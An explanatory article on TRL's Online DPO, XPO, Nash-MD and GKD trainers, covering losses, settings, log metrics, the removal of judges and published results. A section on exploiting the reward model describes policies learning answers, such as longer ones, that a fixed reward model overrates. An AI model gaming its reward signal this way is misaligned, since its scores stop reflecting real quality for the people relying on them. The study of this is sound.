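# TRL's online preference and distillation trainers: Online DPO, XPO, Nash-MD and GKD

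## What the four trainers share and where their feedback comes from

TRL is Hugging Face's open-source Python library for post-training, the stage after pretraining in which a model that predicts text is trained to follow instructions. According to Hugging Face's *TRL v1.0* (2026), the announcement of the library's first stable major version, TRL implements more than 75 post-training methods and has three million downloads a month. Most methods come as a "trainer", a Python class that takes a model, a dataset and some settings and runs the training loop. In four of these trainers (OnlineDPOTrainer, XPOTrainer, NashMDTrainer and GKDTrainer), the model generates text during training and learns from feedback on that text.

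### Online training, the reference model and the DPO loss

Offline training uses a fixed dataset collected before the run. For preference training, each row holds a prompt, a better completion and a worse one. Often a different model wrote those completions, so the data may include mistakes that the policy (the model in training) never makes and miss ones that it does. In online training, the policy generates new completions for a batch of prompts at each step, a feedback source rates them, and the trainer updates the policy before the next batch. This adds generation time to every step and requires a feedback source that runs throughout training.

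A policy under this kind of pressure can drift towards odd text that happens to score well. The usual restraint is a reference model, a frozen copy of the starting model. Training then favours high scores but charges for distance from the reference, and the measure of distance is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = average, over completions y drawn from π, of log [ π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ]

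Here x is the prompt and π(y | x) is the probability the policy gives completion y. The divergence is zero when the two models agree, and it depends on which model comes first. Suppose only two completions are possible, and the policy gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 while the reference gives each 0.5. The divergence is 0.37 with the policy first and 0.51 with the reference first.

Feedback in the three preference trainers starts as scores. A reward model takes a prompt and one completion and returns a single number, r. The Bradley-Terry rule converts two such numbers into the probability that a rater would prefer the first completion:

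P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Only the difference counts. Scores of 3 and 2 give a probability of 0.73, and so do scores of 103 and 102.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues published in 2023, applies the same rule to a different kind of score. Consider the policy that achieves the highest average reward minus β times the KL divergence. Its probabilities are proportional to π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β). Solving that for r gives β times a log-ratio of probabilities, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The extra term cancels when one subtracts the scores of two completions for the same prompt, so the log-ratio can do the work of a reward. Its name is the implicit reward:

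r̂(x, y) = β · log [ π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ]

For a chosen completion y⁺ and a rejected completion y⁻, the DPO loss is the negative logarithm of the Bradley-Terry probability:

L = −log σ( r̂(x, y⁺) − r̂(x, y⁻) )

At the start of training the policy equals the reference, so both implicit rewards are zero and the loss is log 2, or 0.69. The default β in Hugging Face's *Online DPO Trainer* is 0.1. If training then doubles the probability of the chosen completion and halves that of the rejected one, the difference in implicit reward is 0.1 × log 4, or 0.14, and the loss falls only to 0.63. A larger β produces a larger reward difference from the same shift, so the policy reaches a low loss while still close to the reference.

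Ordinary DPO needs no reward model because the dataset already records which completion is better. When the policy generates its own completions, they are unlabelled, so the trainer needs another source of feedback.

### How the classes fit together

OnlineDPOTrainer is the base class for the preference methods. XPOTrainer and NashMDTrainer are subclasses that inherit its settings and replace the DPO loss with their own. The configuration in Hugging Face's *XPO Trainer* adds one setting, `alpha`, and the one in Hugging Face's *Nash-MD Trainer* adds `mixture_coef`. All three trainers need a dataset that contains only prompts.

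Unlike the other three, GKDTrainer is a wrapper around SFTTrainer, TRL's trainer for supervised fine-tuning (learning to imitate example answers). Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* lists a teacher model as its extra argument. The teacher's probabilities for each next token are the feedback, so GKDTrainer doesn't need a reward model. It does need whole conversations, including the answers.

| Trainer | Built on | Dataset | Feedback |
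|---|---|---|---|
| OnlineDPOTrainer | the general Trainer class | prompts | one or more reward models or Python functions |
| XPOTrainer | OnlineDPOTrainer | prompts | one reward model |
| NashMDTrainer | OnlineDPOTrainer | prompts | one reward model |
| GKDTrainer | SFTTrainer | conversations | a teacher model |

This inheritance is unusual for the library. Hugging Face now argues against generic class hierarchies and accepts duplicated code because, it says, post-training methods change too fast for shared abstractions to last. One drawback of the older approach is that the XPO and Nash-MD configurations inherit settings that do nothing useful there. For example, both list `reward_weights`, which balances several rewards, although each trainer's documentation provides for only one reward model.

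### Setting up the feedback

All three preference trainers take their feedback source through the `reward_funcs` argument, but the values it accepts depend on the trainer. OnlineDPOTrainer takes a reward model already in memory, the name or path of one, a Python function, or a list of these. A Python function receives the prompts and completions and returns a number for each completion, which suits quick checks such as whether an answer is valid JSON. XPOTrainer and NashMDTrainer take a model, so moving an Online DPO script with a custom function to XPO will probably mean replacing the function.

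Given a list of reward functions, OnlineDPOTrainer adds their rewards together, weighted by `reward_weights`. Suppose a reward model gives completion A a score of 2.0 and completion B a score of 1.5, while a format check gives A 0 and B 1. With both weights set to 1, B scores higher, 2.5 to 2.0. With the format check's weight cut to 0.2, A scores higher, 2.0 to 1.7. Reward models have no common scale, so it helps to check the range of scores each one produces before choosing weights.

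A tokenizer splits text into numbered pieces, and the numbering differs between model families. If a reward model receives numbers from another family's tokenizer, it scores a different text from the one the policy generated. The chat template, which wraps each turn of a conversation in special markers, must also match. Hugging Face warns XPO and Nash-MD users that a mismatch can lead to incorrect scores. The mismatch may not raise an error, so training could continue on bad feedback. OnlineDPOTrainer helps prevent tokenizer mismatches with `reward_processing_classes`, which assigns a tokenizer to each reward model. If the user leaves it empty, the trainer loads each reward model's own tokenizer.

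A model ends a completion by generating an end-of-sequence (EOS) token. If it has not done so within the limit set by `max_new_tokens`, the trainer cuts the completion off, and the reward model may still give the fragment a good score. The `missing_eos_penalty` setting, which is off by default, subtracts a fixed positive amount from the score of any completion without an EOS token.

Two invented scores show what it can do. Completion A runs into the limit and scores 1.8; completion B ends properly and scores 1.2.

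| | A (no EOS) | B (ends) | Chosen | P(A preferred) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 1.8 | 1.2 | A | 0.65 |
| Penalty of 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.2 | B | 0.40 |

Without the penalty, Online DPO would train the policy to write more answers like the unfinished one. A penalty of 0.5 would still leave A ahead at 1.3, which would change nothing for this pair because Online DPO uses only the order of the two scores. The penalty therefore has to be large relative to the usual gap between scores. It also cancels out when both completions lack an EOS token, which may be common because the default limit is 64 tokens, or a few sentences of English. For chat answers, it makes sense to raise the limit before adding a penalty.

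### The rise and removal of judges

For some time the preference trainers could also get feedback from "judges". The changelog at Safety CLI lists pull request 1598, which added judges to TRL, alongside pull request 1809, which added Online DPO. A pairwise judge takes a prompt with two completions and returns 0 if the first is better or 1 if the second is. The October 2024 edition of Hugging Face's *Judges* included PairRMJudge, which used PairRM, a model that compares completions directly. Two other judges prompted a large language model to answer in a single token, by default Llama 3 70B through Hugging Face's interface or GPT-4 Turbo through OpenAI's. A result of −1 meant that the comparison had failed, which the calling code had to handle. The interface also had an option to shuffle the two completions, to guard against models that favour whichever answer comes first.

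Version 0.12 then added an option for PairRMJudge to return soft scores, which give the probability that the first completion is better, scaled by a temperature, according to the release notes, *Major and breaking changes*. In version 0.13, Hugging Face added AllTrueJudge, which combines several yes-or-no judges and returns 1 only if all of them do. The judges shared a common interface but were not interchangeable, because AllTrueJudge tests a single completion against a set of constraints, while the `judge` argument of OnlineDPOTrainer required a pairwise judge.

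Hugging Face said in March 2026 that the judge abstraction "was never really used", did not match how people evaluated outputs, and added indirection without value. The documentation's example of a custom judge is named PrefersShorterJudge, but its code returns 0, meaning that the first completion is better, when the first completion is longer. Running the example would have given [1, 0], not the [0, 1] printed on the page. The error was there in October 2024 and remained in the edition of Hugging Face's *Judges* for the v1.0 release candidate. This is weak evidence that the feature was little used, since popular software also has documentation errors, but anyone who tried the feature could easily have found this one.

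Hugging Face's *Online DPO Trainer* documentation from the time of v0.27.0 still used PairRMJudge in its opening example. By mid-April 2026, the constructor in the documentation no longer had the judge argument, and the v1.3.0 edition also lacks it. Hugging Face therefore removed the argument between v0.27.0 and mid-April, a period that includes the v1.0 release. The judge classes themselves were still in the repository on 31 March, as legacy code.

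The documented interface no longer includes judges, which could compare two completions side by side. It now takes only a score for each completion. In the paper behind Online DPO, the feedback came from a prompted language model that compared pairs, and the theory of Nash-MD also calls for a model that does this. Users can still get feedback from a language model by writing a Python function that prompts one for a score, but only OnlineDPOTrainer supports such functions.

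An older tutorial needs changes in its imports and in one argument:

```python
# 2024 style
from trl import OnlineDPOTrainer, PairRMJudge
trainer = OnlineDPOTrainer(..., judge=PairRMJudge())

# v1.3.0 style
from trl.experimental.online_dpo import OnlineDPOTrainer
trainer = OnlineDPOTrainer(..., reward_funcs="trl-lib/Qwen2-0.5B-Reward")
```

On the command line, `--judge pair_rm` becomes `--reward_model_path` with the name of a reward model, and `--warmup_ratio 0.1` becomes `--warmup_steps 0.1`. The earliest tutorials, which follow an early edition of Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, pass `reward_model` and `tokenizer`, which are now called `reward_funcs` and `processing_class`. The v0.27-era page's instructions for replacing a judge are inconsistent: the snippet uses `reward_processing_class`, but the constructor lists only the plural, `reward_processing_classes`. Leaving the argument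 out avoids the problem. These edits don't reproduce the old experiment, because a reward model and PairRM will rank some pairs differently. Reproducing it requires a TRL version that still accepts judges.

### Where the trainers stand in the library

Hugging Face added OnlineDPOTrainer in v0.10 and the other three trainers in v0.11, both in 2024. In v0.26.0, released in December 2025, it moved all four trainers and the judges from the main library into a separate module, `trl.experimental`, and added a warning for code that used the old import paths. Hugging Face's *Releases* lists the pull requests for the move as 4473 (Online DPO), 4474 (GKD), 4477 (Nash-MD), 4485 (XPO) and 4439 (judges).

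The move left users with fewer guarantees. TRL's stable part follows semantic versioning, so a change that breaks existing code has to wait for a new major version. According to Hugging Face's *Experimental Features*, anything in the experimental part may change or disappear in any release, including patch versions, without a deprecation period. Maintainers may also leave bugs there unfixed. A project that depends on one of the four trainers should therefore pin the exact version of TRL it installs.

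Hugging Face says it can move an experimental trainer back to the stable part of *TRL* if the method is used enough to justify the work of maintaining it. In March 2026 the company named its next candidates for promotion, listing GKD with a "possibly" and leaving out Online DPO, XPO and Nash-MD. By August a newer class, DistillationTrainer, had become stable, but the library's list of trainers still marked these four as experimental. In September, when the library had reached v1.13.0, OnlineDPOTrainer was still in the experimental module.

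The example scripts are less well preserved than the classes. In June 2026, Hugging Face's *Examples* listed a basic script for each trainer in the folder `examples/scripts`: `online_dpo.py`, `xpo.py`, `nash_md.py` and `gkd.py`. (The Online DPO page calls its script `dpo_online.py`.) That summer, after v1.9.0, Hugging Face reorganised the folder so that each example has a directory named after its method and task. The new index in *Examples* has only one entry for any of the four trainers, `online_dpo_visual_math`, which trains a model that handles images as well as text. The XPO and Nash-MD pages of August 2026 still direct readers to `examples/scripts/xpo.py` and `examples/scripts/nash_md.py`. Basic scripts have moved to the `trl` command, which has subcommands such as `trl sft` and `trl dpo`. For XPO and Nash-MD, the short program at the top of each trainer's page is the safer place to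 start.

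## Training with Online DPO

Online DPO applies the DPO loss to pairs of completions that the policy has just generated. *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* (Guo, Zhang et al., 2024) introduced the method. TRL keeps the paper's training loop but picks the better completion differently.

### One training step

1. The trainer takes a batch of prompts and samples two completions for each from the current policy.
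2. The reward model or function scores both completions.
3. The trainer labels the higher-scoring one chosen and the other rejected. The size of the gap between the scores plays no part.
4. The policy and the reference model each compute the log-probability of both completions.
5. The trainer computes the loss from these four numbers and updates the policy.

If the log-ratio in the implicit reward is +2 for the chosen completion and −1 for the rejected one, the policy is about 7.4 times as likely as the reference to generate the first and 0.37 times as likely to generate the second. With β at 0.1, the implicit rewards are 0.2 and −0.1, so the margin is 0.3 and the loss is −log σ(0.3), or about 0.554.

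The update raises the log-probability of the chosen completion and lowers that of the rejected one, each with a weight of β · (1 − σ(margin)). That weight is 0.050 at the start of training and 0.043 for this pair. The loss depends only on the difference between the log-ratios, so values of −1 and −4 would give the same loss even though the policy had become less likely to write either completion.

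This default loss is called `sigmoid` in the configuration. The alternative, `ipo`, has a target. If d is the difference between the two log-ratios, the IPO loss is (d − 1/(2β))², which is lowest when d equals 1/(2β). With β at 0.1 the target is 5:

| Log-ratio difference d | Sigmoid loss | IPO loss |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.554 | 4 |
| 5 | 0.474 | 0 |
| 7 | 0.403 | 4 |

The sigmoid loss keeps falling as the gap widens, while the IPO loss rises once the gap passes its target. The two losses need different values of β. Guo and colleagues used 0.1 for DPO and 1.0 for IPO, which puts the IPO target at 0.5. Switching TRL to `ipo` and leaving β at 0.1 makes the target 5, ten times as large.

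The policy's weights affect both which completions it samples and the probability it assigns to them. Guo and colleagues ignore the first effect when they compute the gradient and treat the two completions and their labels as fixed data. The update is therefore as simple as in ordinary DPO and doesn't require the value model that many reinforcement-learning methods train.

### Settings to check before a run

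β can be a single number or a list with one value per epoch (one pass through the prompts). With `[0.2, 0.1]`, the trainer uses 0.2 in the first epoch and 0.1 in all later ones, which holds the policy closer to the reference early on. A constant 0.1 has more testing behind it, since both Guo and colleagues and TRL's own benchmark used it.

The default learning rate is 5e-7, a hundredth of the general Trainer class's default and the same as in the original paper. In v0.10.1, the class default was still 5e-5, so an old script that relied on it took much larger steps. Even with a low rate, training can fail suddenly. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* that DPO runs often diverged, and that a larger epsilon in the Adam optimiser made them more stable. Epsilon is a small constant that limits the size of updates when gradients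 are close to zero. TRL calls it `adam_epsilon` and sets it to 1e-8.

The limit of 64 new tokens suits short summaries but not chat: in Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Asynchronous RLHF*, a chat model's answers averaged 198 tokens before Online DPO and 286 after it. Raising `max_new_tokens` alone can cause another problem. The `max_length` setting, 256 by default, caps the prompt and completion together when the trainer computes log-probabilities, and the trainer cuts from the left to fit. With a 300-token prompt and a 512-token completion, the whole prompt would disappear from the calculation. The policy would have written its answer to a question that the loss no longer includes. A safe value is the longest prompt plus `max_new_tokens`:

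```python
training_args = OnlineDPOConfig(
    output_dir="chat-online-dpo",
    max_new_tokens=512,
    max_length=1536,    # prompts of up to 1,024 tokens
    use_vllm=True,
)
```

The sampling temperature, 0.9 by default, controls how random the completions are. A very low value would make the two completions nearly identical, leaving little to compare.

Generation takes much of the time, and the last line of the example switches it to vLLM, a library built for fast text generation. Noukhovitch and colleagues found vLLM 12 times as fast as Hugging Face's transformers library with a 7-billion-parameter model. According to *vllm integration*, a copy of TRL's documentation from April 2026, vLLM by default runs inside the training process and shares its GPU memory, which may run short. vLLM can instead run as a separate server. Hugging Face's July 2026 documentation gave `trl vllm-serve` as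 the command to start one, but by September its *Speeding Up Training* page gave `vllm serve` with several extra options, so it is best to follow the page for the installed version.

vLLM and the training code can give different probabilities to the same token even when they hold the same weights. Hugging Face's *Paper Index* warns that this "silently turns training off-policy" and describes corrections for GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method covered below. Online DPO should be less exposed, because the trainer computes its own log-probabilities for the loss. The mismatch still has a small effect on which completions it trains on.

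### Reading the logs

| Metric | What it measures | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|---|
| `objective/rlhf_reward` | reward score minus β times KL | falls while `objective/scores` rises |
| `objective/kl` | distance from the reference model | keeps climbing after scores level off |
| `objective/scores_margin` | gap in reward score between chosen and rejected | shrinks towards zero |
| `objective/entropy` | how varied the policy's token choices are | drops sharply |
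| `rewards/accuracies` | how often the implicit reward ranks a pair as the reward model does | stays near 0.5 |
| `val/contain_eos_token` | share of completions with an end token | starts low or falls |

Hugging Face calls `objective/rlhf_reward` the ultimate objective and says it should keep rising. It can fall while the raw score improves. For example, with β at 0.1, if the average score rises from 1.0 to 2.0 while the KL divergence rises from 0 to 15, the objective drops from 1.0 to 0.5.

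A shrinking score margin means that the reward model is giving the two completions increasingly similar scores. The policy may have lost variety, in which case entropy will also be falling, or both completions may now be about equally good. In either case the preference labels are closer to random, and the loss gives them the same weight as clearer ones because it ignores the size of the score gap.

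The documentation also treats a rise in the reward of both chosen and rejected completions as a sign of improvement. That advice is risky if it refers to `rewards/chosen` and `rewards/rejected`, which are implicit rewards. The policy wrote both completions, so the average of their log-ratios estimates the KL divergence from the reference. A rise in both curves therefore mainly shows that the policy is moving away from the reference. `objective/scores` is a better guide to the reward model's scores for the answers.

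Even that score doesn't show that answers are true. The documentation's sample output, from a trained half-billion-parameter model, recommends "imperative programming languages (like Haskell or Lisp)" and lists Python as a functional language. Haskell is one of the best-known functional languages. A single answer from a small model is weak evidence about the method, but it is a good reason to read completions during a run. TRL's `LogCompletionsCallback` sends sample completions to the tracking service Weights & Biases.

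### The original experiments

Guo and colleagues prompted a large language model to compare each pair of responses in both orders, and averaged the results to cancel out any preference for position. The policy was PaLM 2-XS, the smallest of the Google models they used, and the annotator was the much larger PaLM 2-L. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts (TL;DR), giving helpful answers and giving harmless ones.

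Human raters then compared the best online model with the best offline DPO model on each task and scored answers from 1 to 5:

| Task | Online preferred | Tie | Offline preferred | Quality, online / offline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR | 63.7% | 28.6% | 7.7% | 3.95 / 3.46 |
| Helpfulness | 58.6% | 21.2% | 20.2% | 4.08 / 3.44 |
| Harmlessness | 60.3% | 35.9% | 3.8% | 4.41 / 3.57 |

In a four-way comparison on TL;DR, raters also compared outputs from online DPO, offline DPO and two reinforcement-learning baselines, RLHF and RLAIF. Both baselines train against a reward model, which is trained on human preferences in RLHF and on AI preferences in RLAIF. Raters chose online DPO 58% of the time, offline DPO 7%, RLHF 6% and RLAIF 3%, and the rest were ties.

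These differences are large, but the comparison with offline DPO changes both the responses and the source of the labels. The offline model was trained on old responses labeled by humans, and the online model was trained on new responses labeled by PaLM 2-L. The results depended heavily on the annotator's size. With PaLM 2-L, online DPO beat offline DPO on 82% of TL;DR prompts, as judged by Google's Gemini Pro. This fell to 47% with PaLM 2-S and 36% with PaLM 2-XS, so on this task online DPO with a weak annotator did worse than offline DPO with human labels.

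In a smaller test in the same paper, Guo and colleagues trained another online DPO policy with the reward model from their RLAIF baseline. The new policy beat RLAIF but won less than 30% of comparisons with the online DPO version that used the prompted annotator. This is the most relevant result for TRL users because TRL's current documentation uses a reward model by default. The paper's main results used the prompted annotator, which was the stronger source of feedback in this test.

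*Direct Advantage Regression* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) found that AI-generated scores agreed with human judgements more often than AI-generated preferences did. Its method, which uses the scores to weight each training example, also outperformed that of Guo and colleagues. Online DPO uses scores only to rank the pair, so a TRL user who prompts a language model for scores gets only part of the benefit.

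A prompted annotator is also easy to redirect. When Guo and colleagues told theirs to prefer "helpful and short" answers, average length fell from about 120 tokens to 90, and "helpful and very short" reduced it to 40. Human quality scores also fell, from 4.08 to 3.72 and 3.26, though the shortest answers still scored just above the untrained baseline's 3.19. A reward model can't be instructed this way, and the nearest equivalent in TRL is to add a second reward function that penalises length.

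### TRL's check on Pythia models

In 2024 Hugging Face tested its implementation on TL;DR with Pythia, a family of open models. This test used a reward model, so it is closer to what TRL users run today. GPT-4o mini judged 1,000 summaries from each model against human-written ones. It chose the 1-billion-parameter model's summaries 33.0% of the time before Online DPO and 62.6% after. For the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the figures were 41.5% and 74.2%. Each figure could be off by about three points by chance, far less than the gains.

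Hugging Face also published a second series, judged by GPT-4, that includes offline DPO:

| Model size | Before | Offline DPO | Online DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 21.0% | 42.2% | 54.2% |
| 2.8B | 27.0% | 51.7% | 74.6% |
| 6.9B | 31.6% | 70.1% | 79.6% |

Online DPO has the highest win rate at every model size, and each online model scores higher than the next larger offline one. Win rates from the two judges aren't comparable, however. GPT-4 gave the 1B online model a lower win rate than GPT-4o mini did (54.2% against 62.6%), but gave the 6.9B one a higher rate (79.6% against 74.2%). Hugging Face gives the training commands for the online runs but not the offline ones, so it's hard to tell how well it tuned the offline baseline. Its v1.3.0 page still describes win rates as rising with model size, but no longer includes the numbers.

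### How fresh the data need to be

Lanchantin and colleagues ran a cleaner test of whether online data help. They started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and varied how often the copy that generates completions received the policy's latest weights: never, every few steps or every step. Even the offline data therefore came from the starting model, and all runs used the same source of reward. They also included GRPO, which samples a group of completions and compares each one's reward with the group average.

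| Training | Math500 | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| DPO, new weights every 10 steps | 57.2 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 59.1 | 54.3 |

The first column is accuracy on maths problems after training with an answer checker. The other two are scores on chat benchmarks, judged by GPT-4o, after training with a reward model. Fresh data helped on both kinds of task, and the gain on AlpacaEval was about four times that of offline DPO. Online DPO and GRPO performed about equally well. These results all come from one starting model.

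Their DPO runs chose each pair from a pool of completions, either a correct answer and an incorrect one or the best and the worst, and skipped maths prompts where the answers were all right or all wrong. TRL's method samples only two completions per prompt. If the policy solves a problem with probability p, the chance of getting one right and one wrong answer is 2p(1 − p), which is at most half. GRPO samples larger groups, so it is probably the better fit for tasks with right-or-wrong rewards.

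Noukhovitch and colleagues, two of whom also contributed TRL's Online DPO trainer, tested how training on older data affects performance. They had Pythia models generate up to 64 batches at once and then train on them in turn, so later batches came from an increasingly outdated policy. PPO, the standard reinforcement-learning algorithm for RLHF, did best with completely fresh data and lost much of its performance as the data aged. Online DPO was the most robust to old data, and at 64 batches it was the only method that still learned a reasonable amount. Larger policies were also more robust. Fine-tuning on the better of two completions was not as robust as Online DPO, which suggests that the contrast with the rejected completion helps.

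This tolerance makes it possible to generate the next batch while training on the last one. With an 8-billion-parameter chat model, this cut training time by 38%. The model's win rate against human-written answers rose from 31.8% before training to 57.2%, the same as with fresh data. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, a 1-billion-parameter model improved from 40.3% to 52.2% with fresh data and to 52.6% with data one step old.

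More recent work also suggests that some training methods can use somewhat old data. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Asynchrony*, found that GRPO becomes unstable on stale completions because a few of them dominate each update. They stabilised training on data up to 128 steps old by adjusting the learning rate and the baseline. *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (2026) presents an off-policy method that matched or beat GRPO on competition maths and code with fewer samples. *Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony* (NeurIPS 2025) reports better results than Online DPO at four times the speed or more. Online DPO's advantage over offline DPO is well supported, but newer methods may make better use of slightly old data.

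### Exploiting the reward model

Online training also gives the policy more chances to find answers that the reward model scores too highly. The reward model stays fixed while the policy changes, so its scores may become less reliable.

Lanchantin and colleagues' reward model tended to score long answers higher, and answers grew longer in their online and semi-online chat runs, so they adjusted for length when choosing which checkpoint to keep. The AlpacaEval scores above also correct for length, so longer answers alone are unlikely to explain the gain. Guo and colleagues had the same problem with their prompted annotator, but found that online DPO still had the highest quality when they compared answers of similar length.

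To measure how much policies exploit a reward model, Noukhovitch and colleagues treated a large "gold" reward model as ground truth and trained policies against smaller reward models that had learned from its labels. With PPO, the gold model rated the policies trained on the freshest data highest, which suggests that fresh data didn't mainly help them exploit the smaller model. Policies trained against larger reward models reached the same gold win rate with less drift from the starting model. Sampling four completions and training on the best and worst reached that win rate in about half the time, but with more drift. This setup can't reveal mistakes that the gold model shares with the smaller ones.

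Offline training has a similar problem. In Guo and colleagues' TL;DR runs, offline DPO's win rate dropped sharply after about 3,500 steps as it overfitted its fixed dataset, while online DPO's win rate kept rising.

Online DPO most clearly damaged skills that the reward model didn't measure. When Lanchantin and colleagues trained a model on chat prompts alone, its Math500 score fell from 47.4 to 35.0 while its AlpacaEval score nearly doubled. Training on chat and maths together, with an answer checker for the maths, gave 57.3 on Math500 and 65.6 on AlpacaEval. When they trained on one task after the other, the Math500 score was 54.7 with chat first and 33.3 with maths first.

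## Changing the comparison: XPO and Nash-MD

Online DPO compares two completions from the current policy. XPOTrainer instead compares one completion from the policy with one from the reference model, and NashMDTrainer compares one from the policy with one from a mixture of the policy and the reference model. Both trainers log separate scores for completions from each of their two sources.

| Trainer | Other completion comes from | What the update does |
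|---|---|---|
| OnlineDPOTrainer | the policy | raises the winner, lowers the loser |
| XPOTrainer | the reference model | the same, plus a small push against the reference completion |
| NashMDTrainer | a policy-reference mixture | raises or lowers the policy's completion only |

The policy starts as a copy of the reference model, so all three trainers begin with the same kind of comparison. Their comparisons start to differ as the policy changes.

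### XPO's exploration bonus

*Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) introduces XPO for cases where the reference model, which is the starting point for training, would almost never write the best answer. In the paper's example, there are two possible responses, with rewards of 1 and ½, and the reference model hardly ever produces the better one. Online DPO will usually sample the worse response twice. Comparing a response with itself gives no training signal, so the policy doesn't change.

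*Exploratory Preference Optimization*, the paper that introduced XPO, proves that for β below about 0.087, Online DPO can remain well short of the best policy for ½ · exp(1/(8β)) rounds. That is about 134,000 rounds with β at 0.01, but only six with β at 0.05. The proof doesn't cover TRL's default of 0.1. The problem could still arise at the default if the reward model's scores have a wider spread, because this makes the same β weaker. It mainly concerns runs that let the policy move far from the reference.

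XPO adds one term to the DPO loss:

L = −log σ( r̂(x, y⁺) − r̂(x, y⁻) ) + α · log π(y_ref | x)

Here y_ref is the reference model's completion, whether it won or lost the comparison. Minimising the new term makes the policy less likely to write that completion and shifts the probability to others. Averaged over many reference completions, this is the same as increasing KL(π_ref ‖ π). The α term therefore pushes the policy away from the reference, while the β term pulls it back by penalising the divergence in the opposite direction, KL(π ‖ π_ref).

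The bonus is based on optimism in the face of uncertainty. The policy acts as though untested responses may be better than the evidence so far suggests. Trying them either earns a higher reward or produces a comparison showing that they aren't better.

TRL's default α of 0.00001 makes the bonus tiny. With β at 0.1 and a margin of zero, the DPO part of the loss acts on each completion's log-probability with a weight of 0.05, which is 5,000 times the bonus's weight. The bonus raises the total push against a losing reference completion from 0.05 to 0.05001 and lowers the push in favour of a winning one from 0.05 to 0.04999. The DPO weight falls to the level of the bonus only when the margin reaches about 9.2, a log-ratio difference of 92. At the defaults, the new opponent probably changes training much more than the bonus does.

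That opponent never improves, so as the policy gets better, it should win more of its comparisons and learn less from each easy win. A wide and growing gap between `objective/model_scores` and `objective/ref_scores` is a sign that a run has reached this stage.

### What the XPO guarantee requires

Xie and colleagues' main theorem limits how far the best policy found after T rounds can be from the optimum. Leaving out constants and logarithms of T, the gap in the KL-penalised reward is at most about

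(V + R) · e^(2R) · √( C · log|Π| / T )

R is the range of the reward, |Π| is the number of policies the model could represent, and V limits how far any of them can deviate from the reference. C, the coverability coefficient, measures how well the best single set of responses could cover everything those policies might produce. In the two-response example, C is at most 2 because an even split covers both. Guarantees for methods without deliberate exploration depend instead on how well the reference model covers those responses, and its coverage can be exponentially worse when β is small.

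The theorem assumes that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry rule and that the model can represent the optimal policy. It also assumes that each round finds the exact minimum of the loss over all the comparisons collected so far. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that the bonus makes this a non-convex problem, which can be hard to solve. TRL instead takes a gradient step on each fresh batch, so the theorem is a reason to try the method, but its guarantee doesn't apply to a TRL run.

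The most obvious weakness is the factor e^(2R), which is about 7 for a reward range of 1 and about 22,000 for a range of 5. Because the gap shrinks only with the square root of T, raising the range from 1 to 2 multiplies the rounds needed by at least 55. Xie and colleagues say that every earlier guarantee under the Bradley-Terry rule has the same exponential dependence. When one response is far better than another, the worse one almost never wins, so learning how large the difference is takes very many comparisons.

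### Evidence and criticism

Xie and colleagues tested XPO on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model in three rounds, each with a large batch of new comparisons. The baseline was the same procedure with α set to zero. The last row shows a model from earlier work by Dong and colleagues, which picked the best and worst of eight responses and so generated four times as many.

| Model | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | GSM8K | TruthfulQA |
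|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 9.1 | 9.4 | 73.5 | 53.4 |
| Iterative DPO, round 3 | 27.3 | 24.9 | 72.9 | 61.8 |
| XPO, round 3 | 29.4 | 27.2 | 76.0 | 59.7 |
| Best and worst of eight | 31.7 | 23.1 | 78.6 | 62.2 |

XPO scored about two points higher than plain DPO on each chat benchmark. Xie and colleagues caution that retraining with a different random seed can change those scores by three or four points, so the lead could be due to chance. XPO also did better at school maths, but slightly worse than DPO on all four extra benchmarks in the appendix, including TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions. After the first round, when α was at its highest, XPO trailed DPO on both chat benchmarks. This is only weak evidence against XPO, since exploration should help only in later rounds.

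The experiment also differs from the published algorithm. It drew both responses from the current policy, although Xie and colleagues warn that this can prevent exploration when β is small. It used an α of 0.00001 in the first round, half that in the second and zero in the third. TRL follows the algorithm, so these scores don't directly test its trainer. `alpha` accepts one value per epoch, and `alpha=[1e-5, 5e-6, 0.0]` comes close to the paper's schedule over TRL's default three epochs. The abstract of *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, as published at ICLR (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2025), presented the work as a theoretical contribution and no longer mentioned the experiment.

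*General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (Li, Oh and Li, 2025) argues that many exploration bonuses don't encourage exploration. It analyses a design that gives the reward model a bonus for making the best achievable objective look high. Under the usual KL penalty, the reward model can increase this bonus by adding the same constant to the reward of every response to a prompt. Neither the Bradley-Terry loss nor the resulting policy depends on that constant, so the bonus has no effect. Under some other penalties, the bonus discourages exploration by favouring responses that are already likely under the reference model.

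The proof names two methods that appeared at about the same time as XPO, but not XPO itself. Li and colleagues propose that a bonus should favour a response less the more often the reference model writes it, and XPO's bonus passes this test. For a response y, the derivative of XPO's bonus with respect to π(y) is −π_ref(y) / π(y), which becomes more negative as π_ref(y) grows. The proof is therefore not a good reason to avoid XPOTrainer. The experiments are more relevant to someone choosing a method, and in these Li and colleagues report that the best version of their own bonus outperformed XPO.

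### Preferences that form a cycle

XPO changes which responses the policy tries but still assumes that each one has a score. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, drop that assumption. They give an example with three raters, each of whom has a perfectly consistent ranking of three responses:

| Rater | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C | A | B |
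| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | A | B | C |

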